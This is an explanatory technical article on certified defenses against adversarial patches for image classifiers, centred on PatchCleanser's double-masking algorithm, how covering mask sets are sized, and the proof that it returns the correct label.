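# Double-masking certification against adversarial patches for any image classifier

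## What does it mean to certify an image classifier against adversarial patches?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image that an attacker can place anywhere and fill with any pixel values to make the classifier return a wrong label. A certified defense is a classifier, or a procedure around one, with a proof that for certain images no patch up to a stated size can stop it from returning the right label.

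*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced double masking, a defense of this kind. The procedure covers parts of the image with masks, runs an ordinary classifier on each masked copy and infers the label from how the predictions agree. It needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so it works with any architecture.

### The patch attack

Early attacks on image classifiers mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice, which requires control over the whole digital image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on being invisible and replaced one part of the image completely. They found the patch by optimisation: paste the current patch into a random photograph at a random position, scale and rotation, compute the probability of a class chosen in advance, adjust the patch's pixels to raise that probability, and repeat. In symbols,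 the finished patch maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where p is the patch, ŷ is the attacker's chosen class, and A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph x with the patch pasted in at location l after a transformation t such as a rotation. The average E runs over photographs, locations and transformations.

Because the optimisation averages over many backgrounds and positions, the patch also works when printed. An attacker can place it in a scene without knowing the camera angle or what else is in view. Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the network VGG16 classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added their printed sticker to the table, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

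Their physical evidence was fairly limited. The sticker had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. An attacker who tailors the patch to a single digital image can use a much smaller one. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cite an attack that reduced accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, to 0% with a patch covering about 2% of the pixels. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, ran a similar test on ResNet-50, a widely used network. With a patch covering 3% of the pixels, 99.9% of its ImageNet predictions were wrong.

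Physical attacks have since multiplied. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, list patches, stickers and printed clothing aimed at classifiers, traffic-sign readers and person detectors. *AdvScene* (2026) studies how well a fixed printed patch works as distance, viewing angle and surroundings change, which is still a research question. Certified defenses avoid this question by assuming an attacker who writes pixel values directly into the image. Such an attacker is at least as strong as one with a printer, provided that the sticker stays inside the allowed region of the picture and changes nothing outside it.

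### What the attacker may do

A proof needs an exact statement of the attacker's powers. Take an image x of W × H pixels, with every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let y be its true label. PatchCleanser's attacker can turn x into any image of the form

r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′

Here r is a W × H grid of zeros and ones, with 0 at every pixel inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and the bold-sounding "1" in (1 − r) is a grid filled with ones. The image x′ is arbitrary and supplies the patch's content. So the first term keeps the original picture outside the patch, and the second fills the patch from x′. A set R lists the allowed grids r, one for each place where the patch may lie, and A_R(x) stands for all the images that the attacker can produce from x. (Some related papers, *PatchGuard* among them, put the ones inside the patch,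 which swaps the two terms.)

In the standard setting, R contains one square of fixed size at every position, including on top of the object. The attacker knows the network's weights and every detail of the defense, and any wrong label counts as a success. The defender knows only an upper bound on the patch's size.

The set A_R(x) is too large to test exhaustively. A 32 × 32 square, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, has 193² = 37,249 possible positions and, with 8-bit colour, roughly 10^7398 possible fillings at each position.

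The attacker may also leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) points out that a guarantee against the square therefore covers every irregular patch that fits inside it. The guarantee does not cover a long thin strip of the same area, which does not fit.

### Why a proof, when one could run attacks

The obvious way to evaluate a defense is to attack it and count the survivors. Chiang and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead. They took two published defenses that clean up the image before classification. Local Gradient Smoothing damps regions where neighbouring pixel values change sharply, as they tend to do inside a patch. Digital Watermarking looks for dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive, and blanks them out. Against an attack computed without regard to the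 defense, both seemed to hold up on ImageNet. Chiang and colleagues then computed the patch with the clean-up step included in the optimisation:

| Defense | Patch size | Accuracy, attack ignores the defense | Accuracy, attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% |
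| Digital Watermarking | 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% |

These attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image, so the right-hand column still flatters the defenses.

Worst-case accuracy counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly for every possible patch content at every allowed position. An attack tests this by searching for a patch that causes a misclassification. If the search fails, the image is counted as robust, though a better search might have found one. Accuracy under a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy.

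A certificate marks an image as robust only when a proof shows that no patch in the threat model can make the classifier misclassify it. The share of certified images is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and future attacks within the threat model cannot reduce it. An image without a certificate may still be safe, since the proof might be too weak to show it. Chiang and colleagues tested their own defense on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 images in ten classes. Their attack with a 5 × 5 patch left 29.1% accuracy on a sample of 400 images, while the certificate covered 24.9%. Worst-case accuracy should lie between the two, allowing for sampling error.

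Papers in this field report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended classifier labels correctly. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the defense provably returns the true label under every allowed patch. Certified robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave the image unchanged, so an image that the defense misclassifies without a patch cannot be certified.

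### Why certification needs the true label

To certify an image, the procedure takes the clean image and its true label and checks that certain predictions all equal that label. A benchmark provides both, but images from a deployed camera are unlabelled and may already contain a patch. *PatchCleanser* states that it does not aim to guarantee correctness for individual images in the wild. A certified robust accuracy of 60% means that no allowed patch can cause an error on 60 of every 100 test images. For a deployed system, this figure is an estimate, and it is fair only to the extent that the images in use resemble the test set.

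When the true label is missing, checking the predictions against the classifier's own answer on the incoming image can show that the answer on a clean image is stable, but not that it is right. This modified check does not work on patched images. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a clean image passes it, no patched version that fools the undefended classifier can pass. Some mask hides the patch, which makes the masked image identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier returns the right label. This disagrees with the wrong label it returns for the unmasked, patched image, so the patched image fails the check.

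The defense still returns the right label for such an input, but we have no way to tell from the input alone that it is one of the guaranteed cases. *MRCert* proposes a procedure that can certify some patched inputs, but it has to apply up to four masks at once.

### Recovery and detection

Everything so far describes recovery, where the defense must return the right label despite the patch. Detection is a weaker aim, where the defense may raise an alert and decline to answer. *CrossCert* (2024) formally defines the two aims separately. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe certified detection as ensuring that every harmful patched version of a certified image triggers the alert.

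Detection is easier to certify than recovery, so its percentages run higher and are not directly comparable with recovery percentages. An attacker can also stop a detection system from answering at all by using a patch that sets off the alarm every time. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) likewise lists frequent reliance on a fall-back as a drawback of detection methods. This may be tolerable where a person can check the flagged image, but a driverless car has no one to do so. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), an earlier defense that also covered parts of the image and worked with any architecture, offered only detection. PatchCleanser was designed to provide recovery.

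### What earlier certified defenses required

Chiang and colleagues built the first certified patch defense on interval bound propagation, which follows ranges of values through a network. Each pixel inside the patch gets the range from 0 to 1, each pixel outside keeps its exact value, and every layer computes ranges wide enough to contain all its possible outputs. If the lowest possible score for the true label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, no patch at that position can succeed. The calculation has to be repeated for every position. The ranges are also loose unless the network is trained to tighten them, and that training took a lot of computation and reduced accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model against a 5 × 5 patch reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy. Chiang and colleagues judged the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

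Levine and Feizi extended certification to ImageNet by using voting. Their classifier looks at one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out, and each band gives one vote for a label. A patch m pixels wide can touch only m + s − 1 of the bands of width s. At worst, it switches all of those votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 2(m + s − 1) votes is safe. With 19-pixel bands on a 224-pixel-wide image, a 32-pixel patch touches 50 of the 224 bands, so the leading label needs a margin of more than 100 votes. *PatchGuard* applied the same principle inside the network. The receptive field of an internal feature is the part of the input image that can influence it. In ResNet-50 it measures 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than an ImageNet image at the usual resolution, so one small patch can affect most features. Xiang and colleagues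 used networks with small receptive fields, 17 × 17 pixels in one case, so that the patch could corrupt only a few features. They then removed features with abnormally large values before adding up the rest.

These defenses gained robustness by limiting the context available to the classifier. A strip of fur 19 pixels wide is weak evidence for a dog, and a network that only combines evidence from such strips makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *PatchCleanser* compares defenses on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. Band voting had 44.4% clean accuracy and 14.0% certified robust accuracy, and the best *PatchGuard* variant had 54.6% and 26.0%. Undefended classifiers of the time reached 80–90% clean accuracy. Few people would deploy a defense that loses 25 points or more on unattacked pictures. Later work, such as *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision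 Transformer* (2022), moved voting to Vision Transformers, networks that split an image into small blocks and relate the blocks to one another. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. *MRCert* lists three voting defenses from 2022 to 2024 with clean accuracy between 69.3% and 71.4%.

### The problem left for double masking

If a mask hid the patch completely, the attacker would control none of the remaining pixels, and any classifier could label the image, however large its receptive field. But the defender does not know where the patch is. The defender can place a mask at many positions in turn, chosen so that at least one of them hides the patch wherever it lies (a covering mask set). At least one masked copy is then free of the patch. Xiang and Mittal, in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of a patched photograph of a dog whose masked copies are labelled "dog", "cat"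 and "fox". These labels do not reveal which copy is free of the patch. Counting votes does not help either, since the attacker knows the masks and can design a patch that makes most of the contaminated copies agree on "cat". The defense has to identify the trustworthy label using only the labels that an unrestricted classifier returns.

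## How are the masks chosen so that every patch location is covered?

The masks have to overlap so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. Without overlap, a defender could divide a 224 × 224 image into 49 squares of 32 × 32 pixels and mask them one at a time. This would hide every pixel at some point, but no single mask would fully hide a 32 × 32 patch that crosses the border between two squares. The masks would hide the patch completely at only 49 of its 37,249 possible positions. The amount of overlap determines how many masks the defender needs and how large they must be.

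### The covering condition

We can describe a mask in the same way as a patch region, by a W × H grid b with 0 at the pixels to hide and 1 everywhere else. Applying the mask to an image x means computing x ⊙ b, which sets the hidden pixels to zero. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues call a set B of masks "R-covering" if

for every r in R there is a b in B with b[i, j] ≤ r[i, j] at every pixel (i, j).

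All entries are 0 or 1, so the inequality fails only where r is 0 and b is 1, which means a patch pixel is still visible. Zhou and colleagues express the same condition by writing the patch region as a grid P, with ones inside the patch, and requiring P ⊙ b to be zero everywhere. They use the plainer name "covering mask set".

A covering mask removes the patch completely. If b covers r, then b ⊙ r = b and b ⊙ (1 − r) = 0, so multiplying the attacked image r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ by b gives b ⊙ x, the clean image under the same mask.

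The definition leaves the number, size and shape of the masks open. A single mask over the whole image satisfies it but leaves nothing to classify. At the other extreme, the defender could use masks no larger than the patch and put one at every position. Xiang and colleagues point out that a 24 × 24 mask has about 40,000 positions on a 224 × 224 image, too many to evaluate. A practical set uses fewer masks, each larger than the patch but smaller than the image.

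### Moving a mask along a row of pixels

The construction is easiest to see in one dimension. Take a row of n pixels, numbered 0 to n − 1, a patch of p consecutive pixels and masks of m consecutive pixels. The first mask starts at pixel 0. Each further mask starts s pixels after the previous one, where s is the mask stride, for as long as the mask still fits in the row. A few pixels may remain uncovered at the right end, so a last mask goes at n − m, flush with the edge. The starting positions are therefore

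0, s, 2s, …, ⌊(n − m)/s⌋ · s, and n − m,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If s divides n − m, the last two positions coincide. In either case the number of masks is ⌈(n − m)/s⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Xiang and colleagues give the example of a row of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide. With masks of width 2 and stride 1, covering every patch location takes five masks, starting at pixels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With masks of width 3 and stride 2, it takes three, starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3.

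Both sets follow the rule m = p + s − 1, which guarantees coverage. To see why, consider a mask starting at pixel i and a patch starting at pixel j. The mask hides the whole patch if the patch starts no earlier than the mask and ends no later, which works out to

i ≤ j ≤ i + m − p.

One mask therefore covers m − p + 1 neighbouring patch positions, and under the rule this number equals s. The mask at 0 covers patches starting at 0 to s − 1, the mask at s covers those starting at s to 2s − 1, and so on without a gap. The last mask, at n − m, covers patch positions up to n − p, the last one that fits in the row. It starts at most s pixels after the previous mask, so there is no gap there either. The same masks also cover any patch narrower than p, because it always fits inside some stretch of p pixels.

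The masks cannot be any smaller at this stride. If they were one pixel shorter, a patch starting at s − 1 would extend one pixel past the end of the first mask and start one pixel before the second, so neither would fully cover it. Neighbouring masks at the regular spacing overlap by m − s = p − 1 pixels, one less than the patch width.

### From a budget to a mask size

A defender usually starts from the number of masks, because every mask costs at least one forward pass. Suppose that the budget is k masks along the row. The patch has n − p + 1 possible positions and each mask handles s of them, so ks must be at least n − p + 1. The smallest stride that satisfies this, and the mask width that goes with it, are

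s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1.

Substituting this value of m into the earlier count gives ⌈(n − p + 1)/s⌉ masks, which can be fewer than k because of the rounding. For example, with n = 224, p = 32 and a budget of 16, the stride is 13 and 15 masks are enough.

A rectangular mask hides a rectangular patch when it contains the patch's full horizontal and vertical extent. The defender can therefore compute the starting positions for each axis separately and place a mask at every combination of the two. The image and patch need not be square, since n, p and k can differ between the axes. Covering patches of several different shapes requires more masks.

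### A worked example

Take the 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image again, with its 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 positions along each axis. Xiang and colleagues use six masks per axis by default. This makes s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The last mask starts at 224 − 64 = 160, and the six masks along one axis are:

| Mask starts at | Pixels hidden | Patch positions handled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–63 | 0–32 |
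| 33 | 33–96 | 33–65 |
| 66 | 66–129 | 66–98 |
| 99 | 99–162 | 99–131 |
| 132 | 132–195 | 132–164 |
| 160 | 160–223 | 160–192 |

Combining the two axes gives 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, each hiding about 8% of the image. For example, if the patch's top left corner is at column 50 and row 140, the mask with its top left corner at column 33 and row 132 hides the whole patch. On each axis, the last two mask positions both cover patch positions 160 to 164, because six masks could cover 198 positions and there are only 193.

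The same formulas apply at other resolutions. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also uses a 6 × 6 grid, and its mask sizes and strides match the formulas: 9 × 9 masks with a stride of 5 against a 5 × 5 patch on 32 × 32 images, and 38 × 38 masks with a stride of 19 against a 20 × 20 patch on 128 × 128 images.

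A defender who expects a larger patch can keep the same number of masks by making each one larger. For a 64 × 64 patch on a 224 × 224 image, six masks per axis need a stride of 27 pixels and a width of 90 pixels, so each mask hides 16% of the image.

### Fewer masks have to be larger

The next table keeps the 32 × 32 patch and the 224 × 224 image, and varies the number of masks. Double masking sometimes applies two masks to the same image, so the last column gives the largest share of the image that any two masks in the set can hide together.

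| Masks per axis | Masks in total | Stride | Mask width | Hidden by one mask | Hidden by two masks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 193 | 37,249 | 1 | 32 | 2% | 4% |
| 12 | 144 | 17 | 48 | 5% | 9% |
| 6 | 36 | 33 | 64 | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 25 | 39 | 70 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 49 | 80 | 13% | 26% |
| 3 | 9 | 65 | 96 | 18% | 37% |
| 2 | 4 | 97 | 128 | 33% | 63% |

With three or more masks per axis, some pair of masks does not overlap, so the last column is twice the one before it, apart from rounding. With two masks per axis, every pair overlaps. A pair in opposite corners hides the most, leaving only two squares of 96 × 96 pixels visible. All four masks in this set also cover the central 32 × 32 pixels, so every masked copy lacks them. This is a drawback because people often centre the subject of a photograph.

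Adding masks helps less and less. Going from 4 masks to 9 narrows each one by 32 pixels, but going from 36 to 144 narrows each one by only 16, and a mask can never be narrower than the patch. When Xiang and colleagues increased the number of masks in experiments on 5,000 ImageNet images, certified robust accuracy likewise rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, found a similar trade-off after moving the masks from the image to a feature map inside the network. Larger strides reduced the number of masks and sped up predictions, but lowered both clean and certified robust accuracy. They use a default stride of 1, where a mask is no larger than the region it has to hide. This is practical because a feature map has far fewer positions than an image has pixels.

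The size of the masks matters because certification tries them in every combination. For a set of 36 masks, Saxena and colleagues count 630 pairs of different masks plus the 36 masks on their own, which makes 666 masked versions of each image. The image loses its certificate if the classifier mislabels even one of them, for example because a pair of masks hides the decisive part of an object.

### Could a cleverer arrangement use fewer masks?

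Staggering the rows of masks like bricks would not take fewer masks than a regular grid. The proof is short and uses only the condition i ≤ j ≤ i + m − p from above, but it does not come from the published papers.

The top left corner of a patch specifies its location. The possible corner positions form a square lattice with n − p + 1 points on each side, or 193 × 193 points in the worked example. A mask of width m = p + s − 1 hides every patch whose corner lies in an s × s block of this lattice. A set of masks therefore covers every patch location exactly when the corresponding blocks cover every lattice point.

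Let K = ⌈(n − p + 1)/s⌉, the number of masks that the grid uses per axis. The K² patches whose corners have both coordinates among 0, s, 2s, …, (K − 1)s all fit in the image, because (K − 1)s is at most n − p. The corners of any two of these patches are at least s apart on some axis. A single mask can't hide both, because it only hides patches whose corners lie within one s × s block. Any covering set therefore needs at least K² masks. The grid has exactly K², so it is the smallest possible set for its mask size.

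In the worked example, these patches start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 165 on each axis. The first two in the top row occupy columns 0 to 31 and 33 to 64. Together they span 65 columns, so a mask 64 columns wide cannot cover both.

Letting a mask extend past the edge of the image doesn't help, since the part outside covers no pixels. Irregular masks that fit inside an m × m square don't help either.

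For a budget of k² equal square masks, the formula gives the smallest mask size that still covers every patch location. A budget between two square numbers may not allow smaller square masks. In the worked example, 30 square masks have to be 70 pixels wide, the same as 25. The extra five help only if the masks can be rectangular, because a 5 × 6 grid allows masks of 70 × 64 pixels.

### The covering theorems in CertMask

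Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, also turn patches into points, but use the centre of the patch and treat positions as continuous lengths. Their first theorem says that a mask from i to i + m hides a patch of width p centred at C if and only if

i + p/2 ≤ C ≤ i + m − p/2.

This interval has length m − p. Their second theorem concludes that a row of length n needs at least ⌈n/(m − p)⌉ masks.

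For the worked example, this formula gives 224/32 = 7 masks per axis, or 49 in total, but 36 masks of the same size are enough to cover every patch inside the image. The formula gives more mainly because Lyu and colleagues let the centre of the patch lie anywhere from 0 to n, which includes patches that stick out halfway over the edge. Their own threat model rules these patches out. If the patch must stay inside the image, its centre can only range over a length of n − p, which gives 192/32 = 6 masks per axis.

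Measuring lengths instead of counting pixels also inflates the number slightly. Patches start at whole pixels, so a length of m − p contains m − p + 1 starting positions. In the six-pixel row with a patch of width 2 and masks of width 3, the published formula gives 6 masks. Keeping the patch inside the row lowers this to 4, and also counting pixels gives the correct 3. The second theorem therefore does not give the minimum for the usual patch attack, and a defender who followed it would use more masks than necessary.

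For two dimensions, Lyu and colleagues compare areas. Let X be the width of the image divided by the mask's covering length m − p, and let Y be the same ratio for the height. Each mask covers an area of (m − p)², so at least ⌈XY⌉ masks are necessary. Their grid uses ⌈X⌉⌈Y⌉. According to their fourth theorem, the grid never needs more than twice the area bound, with the worst case when X and Y are both just above 1. The grid then has four masks and the area bound is two. (They state the underlying inequality for all positive X and Y, but it can fail when one of them is below 1. With X = 0.1 and Y = 10, the grid needs 10 masks and the area bound is 1. This would take a mask wider than the image, so it hardly matters in practice.)

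The factor of two arises entirely because the area bound is too low. If X = Y = 1.01, for example, two unit squares have more than enough area to cover a square of side 1.01, but covering it takes four, because no unit square contains two of the larger square's corners. The argument with widely spaced patches also works for centres and shows that ⌈X⌉⌈Y⌉ masks are always necessary. The grid in *CertMask* is therefore optimal for the range of positions it assumes, which is a stronger result than the paper's.

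*CertMask* needs more than a single layer of masks, because its decision rule relies on several masks hiding the patch at once. The third theorem states that hiding every possible patch with at least c masks takes at least c⌈XY⌉ masks in total. The proof has a gap, because comparing areas shows only that the total is at least ⌈c · XY⌉, which can be smaller than c⌈XY⌉. The theorem is still true for ordinary masks in one piece, since each of the widely spaced patches needs c masks of its own. Repeating the grid c times, which Lyu and colleagues call Replicated Tiling, therefore uses as few masks as possible.

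This does not hold for the second layout, Offset Tiling, which shifts the copies of the grid against each other. A mask that runs off one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge, so it can consist of separate pieces. If c = a · b, this layout needs ⌈aX⌉⌈bY⌉ masks. With X = Y = 1.5 and a = b = 2, nine masks hide every patch four times, while the third theorem would require twelve.

Lyu and colleagues use Offset Tiling for their main experiments, with 48-pixel masks against a 2% patch. They split sixfold coverage into a = 3 and b = 2. For a patch 32 pixels wide, X and Y are both 224/16 = 14, so their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. A single covering grid of 48-pixel masks needs 144.

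## How does double masking choose a label, and why can no patch change it?

With a covering mask set, at least one masked copy of an attacked image contains no patch pixels. The defender doesn't know which copy this is, but can find out by masking again. If the first mask already hides the patch, a second mask only covers a little more of a normal image, so the label should stay the same wherever the second mask goes. If part of the patch still shows, one of the second masks will hide it, and the label should change back to the correct one.

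### The algorithm

The defender needs an image, a classifier and a covering mask set. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues define the following steps:

1. First round: apply each mask to the image on its own and classify each masked copy. The most frequent label among these one-mask predictions is the majority label. Every one-mask prediction with a different label is a disagreer.
2. Case I: if there are no disagreers, return the label that all the predictions share.
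3. Second round: otherwise, go through the disagreers one at a time. Keep the disagreer's mask on the image, add each mask of the set in turn as a second mask, and classify each result.
4. Case II: if all these two-mask predictions equal the disagreer's label, return that label and stop. If not, discard this disagreer and try the next one.
5. Case III: if no disagreer passes this test, return the majority label.

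The published pseudocode for Case II only checks that the two-mask predictions are all the same. This is equivalent to checking that they all match the disagreer's label, because one of them always does. One of the second masks is the disagreer's own mask, and applying a mask twice has the same effect as applying it once, so that prediction equals the disagreer's label.

With 36 masks, a single disagreer can overrule the other 35 predictions. The design allows this because the attacker may control those 35. The algorithm never runs the classifier on the unmasked image.

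### Two attacks on a row of six pixels

The earlier example has a row of six pixels, a patch two pixels wide and three masks, each three pixels wide. Mask A hides pixels 0 to 2, mask B hides 2 to 4 and mask C hides 3 to 5. The attacker controls pixels 4 and 5, so only C hides the whole patch. B leaves pixel 5 visible, and A leaves both patch pixels visible.

The true label is "dog". Suppose the classifier returns "dog" on the clean row under every mask and every pair of masks. (A and C together hide all six pixels, so we have to assume it labels a blank row "dog" too. On real images the masks are much smaller relative to the picture.) The table shows two possible attacks. A dash means the algorithm does not need the prediction.

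| Masks applied | Visible pixels | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | cat | cat |
| B | 0, 1, 5 | cat | dog |
| C | 0, 1, 2 | dog | dog |
| C, then A | none | dog | – |
| C, then B | 0, 1 | dog | – |
| C, then C | 0, 1, 2 | dog | – |
| A, then A | 3, 4, 5 | – | cat |
| A, then B | 5 | – | cat |
| A, then C | none | – | dog |

In the first attack, the patch makes the classifier return "cat" under A and B, so "cat" is the majority label. The only disagreer is the prediction under C, which is the true label, "dog". The algorithm keeps C on the image and adds each mask in turn. None of the resulting images contains a patch pixel, so the classifier returns "dog" each time, as it did on the clean row. The disagreer passes, and the algorithm returns "dog" through Case II.

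In the second attack, the patch is weaker and doesn't change the prediction under B, so "dog" is the majority label and the prediction under A, "cat", is the disagreer. The attacker can still produce "cat" when B is the second mask, because the attacker controls pixel 5, the only visible pixel. But when C is the second mask, it hides the patch and the classifier returns "dog". This one prediction is enough to discard the disagreer. No other disagreers are left, so the algorithm returns "dog" through Case III.

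To stop C from passing in the first attack, or to get A past C in the second, the attacker would have to change the label of an image that contains none of the attacker's pixels.

### Two-mask correctness

Both runs relied on the assumption that the classifier labels the clean row correctly under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues call this two-mask correctness. For a classifier F, a mask set B and a clean image x with true label y, it means that

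F(x ⊙ b₀ ⊙ b₁) = y for every b₀ in B and every b₁ in B.

The two masks may be the same, so the condition includes every one-mask prediction. It does not include the prediction on the unmasked image.

The paper proves that if B is a covering mask set and F has two-mask correctness on x, then double masking returns y for every image in A_R(x), the set of all images that the attacker can produce from x, including x itself.

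### The proof

Let z = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ be any attacked image, and let c be a mask that hides the patch region r. The whole proof rests on the fact that once a mask hides the patch, the masked attacked image is identical to the masked clean image:

z ⊙ c = x ⊙ c.

Adding the same second mask b to two identical images leaves them identical. The classifier therefore returns the same label for both, and two-mask correctness says which label this is:

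F(z ⊙ c ⊙ b) = F(x ⊙ c ⊙ b) = y for every b in B.

In words, every two-mask prediction that involves c is correct, even on the attacked image. The order of the masks doesn't matter, because both orders hide the same pixels. Setting b = c shows that the one-mask prediction under c is also correct. We can now check the three places where the algorithm can return a label.

Case I: all one-mask predictions agree. One of them is the prediction under c, which is y, so the shared label is y.

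In Case II, the algorithm returns the label of a disagreer with mask d because all the two-mask predictions that involve d match that label. One of the second masks is c, and the prediction under d and c is y, so the returned label is y.

The algorithm reaches Case III only if the majority label is y. Suppose the majority label were different. The prediction under c is y, so it would be a disagreer. All its two-mask predictions are also y, so it would pass the second-round test. The algorithm would then have returned a label through Case II, either for this disagreer or for an earlier one, before reaching Case III.

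The algorithm always ends in one of these cases, so it always returns y. (The published proof of the last step says that the algorithm would return the disagreer "via Case III". This is a misprint for Case II, as the pseudocode makes clear.)

The proof makes no assumption about what is in the patch, how the attacker found it or how many one-mask predictions it changes. Knowing the network's weights and the positions of all the masks does not help the attacker. Apart from two-mask correctness, the classifier only has to return the same label every time it is given the same input. A network that uses randomness during classification would not meet this requirement. On an image with two-mask correctness, the attacker can still create disagreers and force the defender to run second rounds, which slows the defense but does not change its answer.

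### What the majority vote is for

In Case III, the proof uses only the fact that every prediction with a label other than the majority label is a disagreer. No part of the proof requires the majority label to be the most frequent one, so the theorem would still hold if the defender replaced it with the least frequent label, a random label or a fixed label.

In the six-pixel row, double masking returns "dog" however a three-way tie is broken. Suppose the patch makes the classifier return "fox" under A and "cat" under B, while C gives "dog". The pseudocode has no rule for breaking this tie. If we choose "dog" as the majority label, the disagreers are A and B. Both fail when C is the second mask, so the algorithm returns "dog" through Case III. If we choose "cat", the disagreers are A and C. A fails and C passes, so the algorithm returns "dog" through Case II. Choosing "fox" gives "dog" in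 the same way.

A mask is stable on an image if the label under that mask stays the same whichever second mask we add. Any two stable masks give the same label. If mask d is stable with label L and mask e is stable with label M, then the image under both masks has label L because d is stable, and label M because e is stable, so L = M.

If any mask is stable, double masking returns its label. When this label differs from the majority label, the stable mask belongs to a disagreer, which passes in Case II. When the two labels are the same, no disagreer can be stable, so the algorithm returns the majority label through Case I or Case III. The order in which the algorithm tries disagreers doesn't matter, because all those that pass have the same label.

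The vote decides the answer only when no mask is stable. This cannot happen on an attacked version of an image with two-mask correctness, because the mask that hides the patch is stable. The vote therefore only affects images that are not certified. It is a sensible default for them because the most frequent label is right on most unattacked images, and choosing it leaves the fewest disagreeing masks to check.

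The exact wording of the second-round rule matters more than the vote. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) says that the defense returns the majority label if no disagreer passes or if more than one does. Taken literally, this rule would break the guarantee. In the 6 × 6 grid for a 32 × 32 patch, a patch whose left edge is between columns 160 and 164 can lie inside two masks. If it makes the classifier return "cat" under the other 34 masks, the two remaining predictions are both "dog" and both pass. The literal rule would then return "cat". Saha and colleagues state that they follow PatchCleanser's procedure, so this is probably an error in the description, not a different defense.

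### Certifying an image

To certify a labelled clean image, the defender checks the two conditions of the theorem:

1. Check that the mask set is a covering set for the patches in the threat model. If it isn't, the image is not certified.
2. Apply every pair of masks to the clean image and classify the result. If any label differs from the true one, stop; the image is not certified.
3. If every label is correct, the image is certified.

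With 36 masks there are 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs. Since the order of the masks makes no difference, the number of distinct pairs is

36 · 37 / 2 = 666.

In general, N masks give N(N + 1)/2 pairs, so a 3 × 3 grid has only 45.

For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, the procedure needs at most 666 predictions on the clean image to determine whether the image can be certified for all 37,249 patch positions and every possible filling. It does this without creating a patch or running an attack. The 50,000 validation images of ImageNet need up to 33.3 million forward passes, or 64.8 million if the program evaluates both orders of each pair. The program can skip some of these passes by moving to the next image at the first wrong label. This computation is needed to evaluate the defense before deployment, not to classify incoming images.

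Some images can't pass with any reasonable classifier. Saha and colleagues show examples in which two masks together completely hide the object and nothing left visible indicates the label. In other examples, a person can still recognise the object but the classifier gets it wrong, and better training can help with these.

### An image can be safe without a certificate

Two-mask correctness is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. For example, suppose the classifier for the six-pixel row labels a blank row "cat" and every other row "dog", and every pixel of the clean row has a value strictly between 0 and 1. The true label is still "dog". Of the six distinct pairs of masks, only A and C together produce a blank row, and so the label "cat". Because of this one error, the row is not certified.

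But no two-pixel patch can make the defense return a wrong label. Each mask leaves three pixels visible, and the patch can set at most two of them to zero, so a copy with one mask is never blank. All three one-mask predictions are therefore "dog", and the algorithm returns "dog" through Case I.

A modified classifier also returns "cat" whenever pixel 5 is visible and has the value 1. This changes none of the six predictions on the clean row, but an attacker who controls pixels 4 and 5 can set pixel 5 to 1 and get "cat" under A and B. The prediction under C is still "dog", but adding A produces a blank row, which the classifier labels "cat". The algorithm therefore discards this disagreer and returns "cat" through Case III.

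Both classifiers make the same six clean predictions, but only one is safe. A certification method that uses only these predictions has to reject both, or it would wrongly certify the unsafe one. Certifying the safe one would require information about how it behaves on patched images, which is hard to get for an arbitrary network. Double masking was designed to work without that information.

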